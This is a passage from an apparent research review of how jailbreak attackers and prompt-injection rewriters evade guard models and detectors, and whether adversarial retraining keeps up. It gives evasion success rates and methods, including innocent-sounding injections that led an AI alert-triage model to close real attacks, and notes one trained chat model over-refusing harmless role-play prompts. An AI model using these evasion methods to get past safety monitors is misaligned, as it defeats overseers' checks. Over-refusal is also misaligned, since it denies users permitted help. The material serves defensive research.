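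StealthRL evades detectors, but its rewrites preserve less of the original meaning than plain paraphrases do. On an automatic check of whether the original and the rewrite imply each other, StealthRL's rewrites averaged 0.32 and plain paraphrases averaged 0.97, so a good share of these evasions might be useless to the person who wanted them.

None of the four detectors was hardened, as far as Ranganath and Ramesh describe them, and they leave adversarial training to future work. Their data contain a hint that it would help at first. The AUROC of Binoculars fell from 0.705 to 0.055, and that of Fast-DetectGPT from 0.661 to 0.089. Both results are far below the 0.5 expected by chance, although Ranganath and Ramesh describe them as close to it. At an AUROC of 0.055, Binoculars nearly always scored a StealthRL rewrite as more human than a real human text.

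The attacker overshot, so a detector that also flagged suspiciously low scores might catch many of these rewrites. A classifier trained on a few thousand of them would probably do better. The rewrites also had unusually high perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. It averaged 149 under GPT-2, compared with 27 for the unaltered machine text. But neither of StealthRL's training detectors penalised overshooting, and an attacker who trained against a detector that did would have a reason to avoid it.

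RADAR is the only hardened detector in the two AI-text studies, and Cheng and colleagues attacked it adaptively. It failed, but it also performed poorly on unaltered text at the same strict false-positive rate, which weakens the evidence against adversarial training. A hardened version of a detector like MAGE, which detects 84% of unaltered AI text, would be a much better test.

### A detector patched with known evasions

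Few of these studies attack a detector, train it on the evasions that got through, and then mount a new attack on the retrained version. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close with LADE, a detector for harmful requests to chatbots.

LADE doesn't classify the words of a request directly. It feeds the request to the chatbot's own model and looks at the probabilities the model gives to different first words of its answer. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests spreads these probabilities differently when a request is harmful, even if it goes on to comply. LADE keeps the probabilities of the 500 tokens that best separate harmful from harmless requests and compares them with those for a stored set of known harmful requests. If *d*(*q*) is the average distance from request *q* to its five nearest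 neighbours in that set, LADE blocks the request when

*d*(*q*) ≤ τ

where τ is the threshold. An attacker therefore has to move the request far enough away from all the stored examples.

Lee and colleagues first attacked the unpatched detector with GCG, a program that uses gradients to find a short string of tokens which, added to a harmful request, makes the model start to answer it. They then adapted GCG to each detector by giving it a second goal, which was to get past that detector. For this they assumed full access. The target model was Llama 3 8B, and the figures are the share of 50 attacks that each detector caught:

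| Detector | GCG without adaptation | GCG adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

The other four detectors are guard models that run separately from the chatbot. Lee and colleagues suggest that this makes them easier to evade, because the attacker can target the guard and the chatbot more or less independently. Against LADE, the attacker must change the chatbot's first-word probabilities while still getting it to answer, and these two goals partly conflict. The explanation is reasonable, but the figures measure only whether an attack got past the detector, not whether the chatbot then gave a harmful answer.

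The attack was also fairly small, with 128 candidates in each of 200 steps, or 25,600 per request. Nasr and colleagues say GCG usually runs for 500 steps with 512 candidates each, ten times as many. LADE might catch fewer than 48% under a longer attack.

For the patch, Lee and colleagues used a different attack, AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. They stored the AutoDAN prompts that had evaded LADE as a second set of examples, and the patched detector blocks any request that is close to either set. This involves no retraining, but for a detector that works by comparing requests with stored examples, adding labelled evasions plays the same role. They tested the patch on other AutoDAN prompts and then ran the adaptive GCG attack again, this time optimising it against the patched version:

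| | Unpatched LADE | Patched LADE |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN prompts caught (none used in the patch) | 42.0% | 93.5% |
| Ordinary harmful requests caught | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| Harmless requests blocked by mistake | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Caught under the re-optimised adaptive attack | 24% | 48% |

A study that stopped at the first row would have concluded that the patch almost solved the problem. The last row gives a more sober picture. The patched detector had caught 96% before the attacker adapted to it, and re-optimising the attack cut that to 48%. But the patch did help, since the unpatched version caught half as many under the same stronger attack. (The unpatched version's 48% in the earlier table came from the first, weaker attack, so the two figures of 48% aren't comparable.)

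The benefit may be smaller than a doubling. The patched detector blocked 5.4% of harmless requests, more than twice as many as the unpatched one. The unpatched detector might have caught some of the same attacks if its threshold had been loosened until it blocked that many too. It is also unclear whether Lee and colleagues optimised a separate attack against the unpatched version or scored the same attacks with both. If they used the same attacks, the patched version could hardly have done worse, because it blocks everything close to either the original examples or the new ones.

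The adaptive attacker here was a gradient search, not a language model. Lee and colleagues did include static attacks by PAIR, in which a language model writes and revises the jailbreak, and three of the four detectors tested caught a smaller share of these than of any other attack. LADE caught 78% of them, WildGuard caught 55% and Llama Guard 4 caught 30%. LADE caught at least 98% of the attacks made by the other four methods. Language models may therefore be good at finding attacks that a detector like LADE misses, and nobody has yet let one adapt to the patched version.

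### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try gets past the detector with probability *p*, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attacker's chance of success grows quickly with the number of tries. If a detector catches 95% of evasions, an attacker who can make 50 tries has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it. The last column below uses 800 tries, the number of queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed their search.

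| Chance of evading on one try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 800 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 55% |

If each try independently has a small probability *p* of evading the detector, an attacker needs about 0.69/*p* tries for an even chance of success, which is 14 tries at 5% and 69 at 1%. Hardening that makes each evasion ten times less likely forces the attacker to try about ten times as often. That is a modest gain if tries are free and leave no trace, but it may be enough to stop the attacker if the defender blocks accounts after a few flagged messages.

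In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of submissions that succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. But at a 0.4% success rate, an attacker who made 300 independent attempts would still have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once.

However, real tries are not independent, because some attacks are easier to disguise than others. Suppose half the attacks evade detection with probability 0.10 on each try and the other half never do. The average is 5%, as in the first row of the table, but no number of tries can raise the overall success rate above 50%. More generally, whenever *p* varies between attacks, using the average *p* in the formula overstates how many will evade detection after repeated tries, even if the tries for each attack are independent.

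*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) provides a rare measurement of this effect. The study simulates a large company's computer systems, with attacks hidden among ordinary activity. Several detectors raise alerts, and a language model then triages them, deciding which ones human analysts should see. The model is a general-purpose one given instructions, not a hardened detector, but it does the same job of separating attacks from false alarms. An attacker wins if the model closes the alert as harmless.

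Canale used a language model to write text for the parts of the record that an attacker controls, such as the name of a program. The only feedback after each try was whether the triage model had closed the alert. Fixed texts containing direct orders to the triage model had almost never worked. The texts that worked gave plausible innocent explanations for the activity.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the weaker of two triage models, had already closed 19 of 46 suitable attack cases without any help from the attacker. Of the other 27, the attacker got 22% closed on the first try and 56% within eight. If every try on every case had had the same 22% chance, the figure after eight tries would have been

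1 − 0.78⁸ ≈ 86%

The attacker was also learning from each verdict, which should have pushed the result above 86%. The shortfall suggests that some cases resist repeated attempts. For example, if the attacker had a 39% chance per try on 57% of the cases and no chance on the rest, it would succeed on 22% of all cases on the first try and 56% within eight, as Canale observed. This is only an illustration, because two such numbers can always be chosen to fit two results. If it were accurate, though, an attacker who kept trying would level off at 57% instead of approaching 100%.

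With 27 cases, chance could explain part of the shortfall. Gemini 4, the stronger model, shows the same pattern more clearly. It closed 4 of 28 cases unaided, and the attacker got 17% of the remaining 24 closed on the first try. If the tries were independent, about 52% would have been closed after four, but the next three tries got no more cases closed. Four tries are too few to show that the remaining cases would stay open after fifty.

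Restricting when the model could close an alert also helped. Canale let it do so only if its stated confidence was high and the other detectors had not rated the risk as very high. The attacker's success within eight tries fell from 56% to 30% for Flash-Lite, and success within four tries fell from 17% to 8% for Gemini 4. On the ordinary stream of alerts, the restriction raised Flash-Lite's false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

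In Canale's complete system, the riskiest alerts go straight to analysts without passing through the model, and one attack often raises alerts on several linked accounts and machines. An adaptive attacker with four rounds of feedback tried to hide seven attacks from this system. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two of them, but both attacks had also raised another alert that the attacker could not influence, so analysts would still have seen all seven. On three simulated runs that Canale generated after fixing the design, Gemini 4 hid four attacks completely, even though no adaptive attacker was involved.

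## Does repeated retraining keep up?

A patch like LADE's helps until the attacker adapts to it, and then the defender has to patch again. In experiments that ran for several rounds, some defenders pulled ahead of their attacker, others kept level, and one fell behind. But many of the largest reported improvements come from tests against static attacks, which don't adapt to the patched detector.

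The problem is older than attacks by language models. MalGAN, a system from 2017, uses a small neural network to add API calls to a malicious program's feature list until a detector classifies it as harmless. A second network learns to copy the detector's verdicts, which gives the first a gradient to train on. The detector caught all of MalGAN's evasions after the defender retrained it on them, but almost none once the attacker retrained MalGAN against the new detector.

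Mal-D2GAN, a generator of the same kind from 2025, recovered in the same way. But the retrained detector kept catching evasions from one rival generator in that comparison, even after that generator had retrained too. A defender who tested only against that rival would have concluded that retraining works.

### Reading a grid of attackers and detectors

In an experiment with several rounds, researchers can save a copy of the attacker and the detector from each round, then test every attacker against every detector. The table shows the share of attacks that get through a phishing filter in an invented example.

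| | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40% | 10% | 5% | 25% |
| Attacker 2 | 70% | 38% | 12% | 8% |
| Attacker 3 | 85% | 66% | 41% | 15% |
| Attacker 4 | 90% | 80% | 68% | 39% |

Each row of the table follows one attacker, and each column follows one filter. Attacker 1's success rate falls from 40% to 5% by the third filter, which looks like excellent progress. But if the defender stops retraining while the attacker continues, the success rate rises from 40% to 90%, as the first column shows.

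The diagonal pairs each attacker with the filter from the same stage. Its values are 40%, 38%, 41% and 39%, so after three rounds of retraining the filter is no safer against a current attacker than it was at the start. The diagonal matters most because a real attacker has no reason to keep using evasions that the filter now catches. The cells just below it, which pair each filter with the next attacker, also matter because they show the risk between an attacker's update and the defender's response. In this example, that risk stays close to 70%.

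The top right cell shows a different problem. Filter 3 let through only 5% of attacker 1's evasions, but filter 4 lets through 25%. Retraining made the filter worse at catching an old tactic, so an attacker could benefit by going back to it.

In the MalGAN experiment, the retrained detector got a perfect score against the old attacker, but a score near zero once the attacker was retrained too.

### DARWIN: a guard model and its attacker

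*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest experiment of this kind on a separate detector. It trained a guard model against an attacker that kept acquiring new jailbreak strategies, which are reusable ways of disguising a harmful request. The attacker starts with 50 strategies and ends with 200. New ones come from public sources, from combining and altering existing strategies, and from revising those that failed. A candidate enters the pool only if it differs enough from the others and succeeds at least 80% of the time against a small chat model.

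A seven-billion-parameter language model applies the strategies, and nobody retrains it. If one disguise fails, the attacker adds a second and then a third, guided by a table of the sequences that have worked against the current target. Because the attacker's skill is stored in the pool of strategies and the table, it doesn't lose old strategies as it gains new ones.

The guard started as Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model with eight billion parameters, and went through 20 rounds of training. In each round, the attacker tried up to 20 times to make the current guard misclassify each prompt, disguising harmful requests to get them passed and harmless ones to get them flagged. A second language model removed rewrites that changed the original request. Each round used 500 examples: 25 disguised harmful prompts, 225 disguised harmless ones and the undisguised original of each. Over all 20 rounds,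 the guard trained on only 500 disguised harmful prompts.

Qi and colleagues compared this procedure with several alternatives that had the same budget and number of examples. The figures are the average share of harmful prompts caught across nine public test sets:

| Training | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3Guard as released) | 84.7% |
| One fixed set of evasions, made by the 200-strategy attacker | 89.6% |
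| New evasions each round, attacker fixed at 100 strategies | 90.3% |
| New evasions each round, attacker fixed at 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Attacker evolves, but without learning from the current guard | 91.7% |
| DARWIN, both sides evolve | 95.0% |

The second and fourth rows use the same attacker, so the 2.9-point difference between them comes from generating new evasions against the guard as it learns. Letting the attacker evolve as well added another 2.5 points. Training against an attacker that evolved without feedback from the guard worked no better than training against the fixed attacker with 200 strategies, which suggests that attacks aimed at the guard's current weaknesses are more useful than a larger collection of attacks. These results support Nasr and colleagues' argument that training must search for new attacks as the model learns, although the nine test sets contain only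 fixed prompts.

It is less clear whether the other training methods raised as many false alarms as DARWIN, because there are no matching figures for them. DARWIN's guard flagged almost none of the ordinary questions in six standard datasets, but it flagged 2.4% and 20% of two collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. When Qi and colleagues left the disguised harmless prompts out of training, the guard caught more harmful prompts, but the share it flagged of a set of everyday questions rose from 1.2% to 18.5%.

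For the grid, they saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages, from 50 strategies to 200, and tested all 49 pairings on harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The attack was adaptive, meaning the attacker learned from the guard's verdicts over up to 60 tries per request. It succeeded if the guard passed a prompt that still made the original harmful request. They did not check whether a chatbot would have answered that prompt.

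The attacker with 150 strategies got 84% of requests past the guard from the 50-strategy stage. This result pairs a guard with a much later attacker, so it measures the danger of leaving a guard unchanged while attackers improve. Later guards resisted earlier attackers better, so the guard seems not to have forgotten much. The attacker kept its old strategies, which probably helped because they could keep turning up in the training data. Qi and colleagues also say that newly evolved attacks still expose weaknesses. In discussing the grid, they don't give a success rate for the final attacker against the final guard, which is the figure a defender would most want.

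They also tested the guard on 100 harmful requests, using 30 strategies from families kept out of all training. The guard from the 50-strategy stage let through 54% of these prompts, and the final guard let through 26%. The rate was 49% after further training against an attacker fixed at 50 strategies, and 38% after training against one that evolved without feedback. The evolving attacker clearly helped the guard against unfamiliar methods. But this was a transferred attack, and an attacker with 60 tries would presumably have done better than 26%.

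### Populations of attackers and guards

A single attacker and a single defender can settle into a routine in which neither learns anything new. To prevent this, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues trained four attackers and four defenders together (*Peer Pressure*, 2026). Every 50 rounds, they replaced the weakest member of each group with either an altered copy of a stronger member or a blend of two. A member's chance of surviving depended partly on how much its tactics differed from the others'.

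They also changed how each member earns credit. If several defenders face the same attack and defender *i* earns reward *Rᵢ*, its credit is

*Aᵢ* = *Rᵢ* − the average reward of the other defenders facing that attack

Suppose two defenders score 0.3 and 0.5 on a very hard attack. Their credits are −0.2 and +0.2, so training favours the second defender's response even though both did badly. Comparing their scores with the average over all attacks might have penalised both just because this attack was hard.

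One of their experiments used this method to train a guard model with seven billion parameters, placed in front of a frozen chat model. The attackers rewrote harmful prompts to get past it. The final test used 1,725 prompts from WildGuardTest, an existing collection, and a judge that had played no part in training:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 2.1% |
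| WildGuard, an existing guard model | 8.9% | 4.2% |
| Supervised training only | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| One attacker and one guard trained together | 8.2% | 3.7% |
| Populations, with credit measured against the overall average | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Populations, with credit measured against peers | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Supervised training on existing data accounts for 26.8 of the 31.4 percentage points in the drop from 36.0% to 4.6%. Training one attacker and one guard together lowered the rate by only 1 more point, and the populations and peer credit lowered it by the other 3.6. Co-training still halved the number of attacks that the supervised guard let through, with almost no change in refusals of safe prompts.

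The 4.6% figure comes from a static attack. Another test used prompts from the trained attackers, whose success rate against WildGuard rose from 12.4% to 27.8%. Of the same prompts, 9.3% succeeded against the new guard. Those attackers came from the guard's own training, so the test doesn't show how the guard would do against an unfamiliar attacker.

The same project's main experiment tests code review and includes something close to a diagonal. Attackers hide a known type of security flaw in a change to a program, and a reviewing model tries to spot it. An attacker gets a reward only if the program still passes its tests and a real exploit works on it, so an evasion that makes the flaw harmless gets no reward.

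Both sides became much better during training. The attackers' success against the initial reviewers rose from 19% to 37%, and the reviewers' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on flawed and clean changes) against the initial attackers rose from 62% to 89%. But when each attacker faced the reviewers from the same point in training, its success averaged 14% with no significant trend, so the risk stayed about the same.

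A flat line is still useful to the defender. If the reviewers had stopped learning, the attackers would have gained the advantage, as they did against the earliest reviewers. But this protection lasts only while the defender keeps retraining.

### When the protected model does its own defending

CoDeL and CHASE also alternate between attacker and defender, but their defender is the protected language model itself, not a separate detector. The model learns to ignore injected instructions or refuse harmful requests. Both papers are good evidence of how an attacker and a defender change together, but only indirect evidence of how robust a classifier would become.

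In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent's underlying model to resist prompt injections. The attacker, the large language model GLM-5.2, searches a tree of possible injections for each task and keeps a record across rounds of which ones worked, but it isn't retrained. The search favours injections that the agent is slow to act on, because an injection that fits the normal workflow for several steps is harder to recognise than one that makes the agent misbehave immediately.

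After each search, the agent's model trains on the injections that succeeded. It earns separate rewards for refusing the injection and for making progress on the user's task, so it can't do well by abandoning the task. Yang and colleagues froze each side in turn to see what it contributed:

| What changed during training | Attack success at the start | Attack success later |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% by the tenth round |
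| Only the agent's model, against a fixed set of attacks | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, eventually 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The first row roughly pairs each attacker with the defender from the same stage of training, and the attacker's success rate falls across the row. Unlike the code reviewers, this defender improved faster than the attacker it trained against. The third row suggests that the attacker was capable, since its success rate more than doubled against a defender that was not retrained. Without the preference for delayed attacks, that rate reached only 51.0%.

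AgentDojo's test attacks succeeded against the final model 4.2% of the time, down from 36.4% before training. The model also completed 77.9% of its ordinary tasks, up from 63.2%.

Yang and colleagues then tested the model with AutoDojo, the adaptive attack that Liu and colleagues had used on CAD. The attack succeeded 8.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign, the best of the three rival defences, and about 42% against PIGuard. Yang and colleagues say AutoDojo's injections were optimised to defeat the deployed model, which implies that they ran a new search against CoDeL. If so, this was a real test against an outside attacker, and the defence did fairly well. The 8.1% can't be compared with CAD's results because the two tests used different agents.

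CHASE gives a more ambiguous picture. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker by reinforcement learning, without showing it any known jailbreaks. Its reward multiplied two scores, one for getting a detailed answer and one for keeping to the original request, so a rewrite that dropped the harmful part earned almost nothing. The defender was Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model, which learned to refuse the rewrites that had worked. After three rounds, the attacker's own results looked like this:

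| Round | Attempts the model answered | Average usefulness of all attempts (0 to 1) | How convincing the answers were (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.47 | 4.79 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.24 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 76% | 0.22 | 2.38 |

By the first measure the defender was losing, and by the second it was winning. The usefulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a method for grading jailbreaks. A refusal scores zero, and any other answer scores

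(*c* + *s* − 2) / 8

where *c* and *s* rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific it is. On one of the two test sets, BeaverTails, the model answered 52% of attempts in the first round, and those answers averaged 0.94. By the third round it answered 82%, but the average answer scored only 0.16. The product of the two fell from 0.49 to 0.13. On the other set, JailbreakBench, usefulness fell from 0.46 to 0.31 in the second round and then stayed there, while the share of attempts answered rose from 55% to 70%.

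The answers may have become less useful because the attacker could no longer disguise a request without weakening it, as Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest. The model may also have become worse at answering in general. After the first round, its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, had dropped from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, and it refused more than half of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test of excessive refusals. It refused none of 100 ordinary requests, so its excessive refusals were mostly of prompts with a fictional or role-playing frame.

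A separate detector couldn't have produced quite the same result, because it can only pass or block a request. If it passes one, an unchanged chat model answers with its full ability. For such a detector, the rise from 51% to 76% would be the more worrying trend, unless the disguises had made the requests less useful.

The model improved against five attacks that were not used in training. Their average usefulness fell from 0.48 before training to 0.27, 0.16 and 0.12 after the first, second and third rounds. PAIR, which revises its attack after each refusal, was the hardest to resist. Its score on JailbreakBench fell from 0.71 to 0.28, but the final model still answered 55% of its attempts.

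### How a training partner can mislead

In all these systems, the defender learns mainly from what its attacker finds. If the attacker finds only a few kinds of attack, training results can overstate the protection.

Success can itself make an attacker narrower. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to attack Phi-4-mini, a small chat model that learned in turn to refuse the attacks. This is again a protected model and not a separate detector, but the measurements concern the attacker. For each of 26 harmful requests, the attacker wrote eight attacks, and Tava measured the average distance *d* between their embeddings. Adding up those distances over the requests gives

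diversity retained = sum of *d* for the trained attacker / sum of *d* for the untrained attacker

In three separate runs, the attacks for each request had become more than a third less varied after 12 rounds (ratios of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63). Against the original version of the chat model, the share of requests for which the attacker's first attempt worked had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. Diversity increased at first in two of the runs, and none met Tava's criterion for a loss of diversity after four or eight rounds, so an experiment that stopped at either point would have missed the problem.

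The defender in this experiment didn't keep up either. The attacker's success rate against the current chat model rose from about 4% in its first three updates to about 40% in its last three. However, the attacker updated twice in each round and the chat model only once, on at most 64 successful attacks, so the result may reflect that schedule more than retraining in general.

The narrowing doesn't seem to come from the defender blocking other options. A follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared a chat model that kept learning with one that stayed frozen. After 12 attacker updates, diversity had fallen to 0.50 against the frozen model but only to 0.89 against the learning one. Attacks that most resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 points more likely to work than those that most resembled an earlier failure. Rewarding an attacker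 only for success therefore encourages it to repeat itself, and a defender that keeps changing makes repetition somewhat less effective. The study ran each condition only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

An experiment in CHASE indicates that training against a single attack method can leave a defender weak against others. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second copy of the chat model in the same way, but only on attacks by PAIR. On BeaverTails, this reduced the usefulness of PAIR's attacks by 87%, but reduced that of another attack method, TAP, by only 9%. The copy trained on CHASE's own attacker reduced them by 28% for PAIR and 46% for TAP. If both copies had been tested only against PAIR, the PAIR-trained copy would have seemed much the better defender.

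To keep attacks varied, DARWIN discards strategies that are too similar to existing ones, and Pahwa and colleagues reward members of the attacker population for being different. When they removed that reward and stopped replacing weak members, the attackers used an average of 3.2 of the six kinds of tactic, down from 5.4, and the reviewer's accuracy fell by 1.2 points. The loss was modest, but the test ran for a fixed number of rounds, and the effect could build up in a longer experiment.

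Retraining can also weaken a defender against attacks it used to resist. Before training, the chat model in CHASE refused 92% of JailbreakBench requests that an attacker had translated into less common languages. It refused 77% after the first round and only 79% after two more. The loss wasn't general, since refusals of translated requests rose on BeaverTails. The attacker's success against the current model could not have revealed the loss, because translation was not one of the attacks used in training.

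A weak training attacker is harder to notice, because every measure taken during training improves. When Yang and colleagues trained the agent's model on a fixed set of attacks, the attacks' success rate fell to zero, compared with 3.2% when they trained it against an evolving attacker. But AgentDojo's test attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against the model trained on fixed attacks and 4.2% against the one trained with the evolving attacker. Pahwa and colleagues found much the same in code review. A reviewer trained against an adapting attacker reached 64.8% balanced accuracy on unfamiliar programs, while one trained against a frozen attacker reached 60.8%, little better than the 59.3% from supervised training alone.

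The most reliable check on repeated retraining is an attacker that the model did not train with. Qi and colleagues ran DARWIN's attacker, with its usual 60 tries per request, against four chat models from two earlier projects, MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment. Each model had trained with its own attacker. DARWIN's attacker succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against the three MAGIC models and on 92% against the Lifelong Safety Alignment model, where it needed about 21 tries on average. Longer co-training would not necessarily have helped these models, since none of the attackers they trained with had used this attacker's methods. DARWIN's own guard has not been tested in the same way. The only attackers that adapted to it were versions of the one it had trained with.

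## What do evasion and hardening cost each side?

CHASE's attacker got more of its requests answered as training went on, but the answers became less useful. Attackers who target a detector have a similar problem, because the change that gets an input past the detector may also stop it from working. In one experiment, automatic rewriting got nearly every prompt injection past a detector but cut the share that worked by more than half. That attacker was fairly weak, though, and a stronger one would probably lose less effectiveness. For defenders, the main drawback of hardening is more false alarms, though producing good training evasions also takes computing power.

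### Passing the detector and still working

An attack's chance of success is the chance that it passes the detector multiplied by the chance that it works once it has passed. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) reports both for several kinds of text meant to steer an AI agent. Ordinary injected commands worked 66.0% of the time with no detector. ProtectAI's detector let 54% of them through and Lakera Guard let 16% through, which reduced the success rates to 35.7% and 10.6%. One alternative passed both detectors every time but steered the agent in only 8.2% of cases. Another worked 60.4% of the time both with no detector and behind ProtectAI, and 47.1% of the time behind Lakera Guard. ProtectAI flagged none of the genuine reviews in the same test, and Lakera Guard flagged 8%.

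The rates behind the detectors are calculated rather than observed, on the assumption that the attacks a detector misses work as often as those it catches. This seems about right for attacks that nobody has rewritten. In *Confidently Wrong*, Md Anas Biswas ran 210 injections against two small language models and found that those ProtectAI-v2 or Prompt-Guard-2 had missed worked 38% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for those they had caught. The assumption is much less safe when an attacker chooses rewrites for their low detector scores.

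Biswas tested that case on 91 of these injections. Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, wrote four paraphrases of each injection, and Biswas kept the version the detector scored lowest out of the original and its paraphrases. He then tried the chosen versions on an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| | Prompt-Guard-2 | ProtectAI-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Originals the detector missed | 59.3% | 64.8% |
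| Chosen versions the detector missed | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Originals that worked | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Chosen versions that worked | 15.4% | 19.8% |
| Chosen versions that were missed and worked | 15.4% | 16.5% |

Biswas points out that about one injection in six got past the detector and worked after being altered. But many of these could already do both before they were altered. Of the 210 unaltered injections, 23% got past Prompt-Guard-2 and worked on the same model, and 29% did so with ProtectAI-v2. The two sets aren't identical, but the attacker would probably have done better by leaving the injections unaltered.

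The selection rule explains part of this. It replaced an injection whenever a paraphrase scored lower, even if the original had already passed the detector, so it risked breaking attacks that didn't need rewriting. A more careful attacker would rewrite only the injections that the detector caught (37 for Prompt-Guard-2 and 32 for ProtectAI-v2) and discard rewrites that failed on a test copy of the target. Biswas calls his figures a lower bound for this kind of attack.

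The loss also varied with the attack. Before rewriting, injections that told the model to replace words with emoji worked all 13 times. After rewriting, 9 of the 13 got past ProtectAI-v2 and worked, but only 4 did so against Prompt-Guard-2. Scam injections worked 8 out of 13 times before rewriting. Afterward, 3 of the 13 got past ProtectAI-v2 and worked, and 5 did so against Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas concludes that rewriting is most effective on the attacks that were already the most potent, which fits the results for ProtectAI-v2 better than those for Prompt-Guard-2.

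Attackers had less to evade than the table suggests. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless standalone prompts, but the same thresholds flagged far more harmless emails and tables: 14.5% for Prompt-Guard-2 and 39.7% for ProtectAI-v2. With the thresholds reset to flag 1% of those documents, Prompt-Guard-2 would have missed 68% of injections with harmful content and 96% of those that merely redirected the model. ProtectAI-v2 would have missed at least 98% of both. Attackers would seldom have needed to rewrite an injection to get past either detector at the reset thresholds.

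### An attack that fooled the detector a little

In *RedVisor*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap between evasion and harm, but the cause is less clear. RedVisor adds a small trained module to a language model. The model first uses the module to write an analysis that points out any injected sentences, then answers the user with the module off and the analysis still in its context.

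The attacker had full access and used GCG, the gradient search, to make RedVisor report no injection. On Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the text RedVisor identified and the text actually injected fell from 0.94 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attack success rose only from 3% to 5% on Llama, from 4% to 7% on Mistral 7B and from 3% to 4% on Qwen2.5 7B. On ordinary requests, Llama's answers won 85.8% of comparisons with a reference model with the defence and 87.3% without it.

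According to the paper, the tokens added to fool the detector garbled the injected instruction. That is plausible, since GCG often produces nonsensical strings. But with an overlap of 0.82, RedVisor was still finding most of the injected text, so the model usually had a warning in its context when it answered. Testing the same altered injections on a model without RedVisor would show whether they still worked. This attack targeted the detector's report, and a separate one targeted the underlying model. The separate attack never succeeded against RedVisor on the same kind of task, and neither attack targeted both at once.

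### When a better rewriter would remove the cost

It is hardest to evade a detector without weakening the attack when the detector reacts to the same thing that makes the attack work. An injection often works because it reads as a command, and a detector may flag it for that reason. If a rewrite hides the command well enough to pass the detector, the agent may overlook it too. A stronger rewriting model could still find wordings that the detector passes and the agent obeys, if such wordings exist. A more capable agent might understand a hint that a three-billion-parameter model misses, but it might also be better trained to ignore it.

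An attacker who pursues both goals seems to lose much less. The guided search by Nasr and colleagues pursued both, and it was nearly as successful against PromptGuard as against an agent with no detector. That attacker also had a much stronger rewriting model than Biswas's and far more tries, so the result doesn't show which advantage mattered most.

When a detector relies on something the attack doesn't need, evading it may weaken the attack very little. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested language models that look for security flaws in code, using edits that still let the code compile. For most of the models, at least one edit hid the flaw in 87% to 100% of the cases they had previously caught, compared with 44% for GPT-5-mini. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that rewriting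 emails to evade a misuse detector generally preserved their meaning and fluency.

Studies that vary the attacker's model give the most direct evidence on whether better models break fewer of the attacks they rewrite. LAMLAD's attacks on malware detectors still worked best with Gemini after hardening, which suggests that the choice of model matters, but a higher evasion rate doesn't mean that Gemini broke fewer of the attacks it rewrote. To measure that, researchers would have to give each model the same attacks, detector and number of tries, then count how many rewrites evade the detector and how many of those still work as attacks.

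A change that helps an input evade one detector may make another detector more likely to catch it. Biswas added text to about 210 malicious inputs to mislead a language model acting as the detector, and that model's miss rate rose from 70.8% to 80.9%. But the same added text lowered Prompt-Guard-2's miss rate from 55.7% to 4.3% and ProtectAI-v2's from 68.1% to 18.6%. A defender who runs two very different detectors could therefore make this kind of evasion counterproductive, although an attacker who knew about both would look for another method.

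### How false alarms add up

Most of the defender's cost comes from harmless inputs, because there are so many of them. Suppose a phishing filter screens a million messages, of which 1,000 are malicious. If it catches 90% of the malicious messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones. Only about 8% of its alarms are right. In general, if a share π of the messages is malicious, the share of alarms that are right is

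π*T* / (π*T* + (1 − π)*F*)

where *T* is the true-positive rate and *F* is the false-positive rate. For half the alarms to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Now suppose that hardening doubles the false-positive rate to 2%. The hardened filter still catches 90% of ordinary phishing, and it raises detection of rewritten phishing from 35% to 75%:

| Filter | Wording of the 1,000 malicious messages | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
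|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not hardened | Original | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Hardened | Original | 900 | 19,980 | 4.3% |
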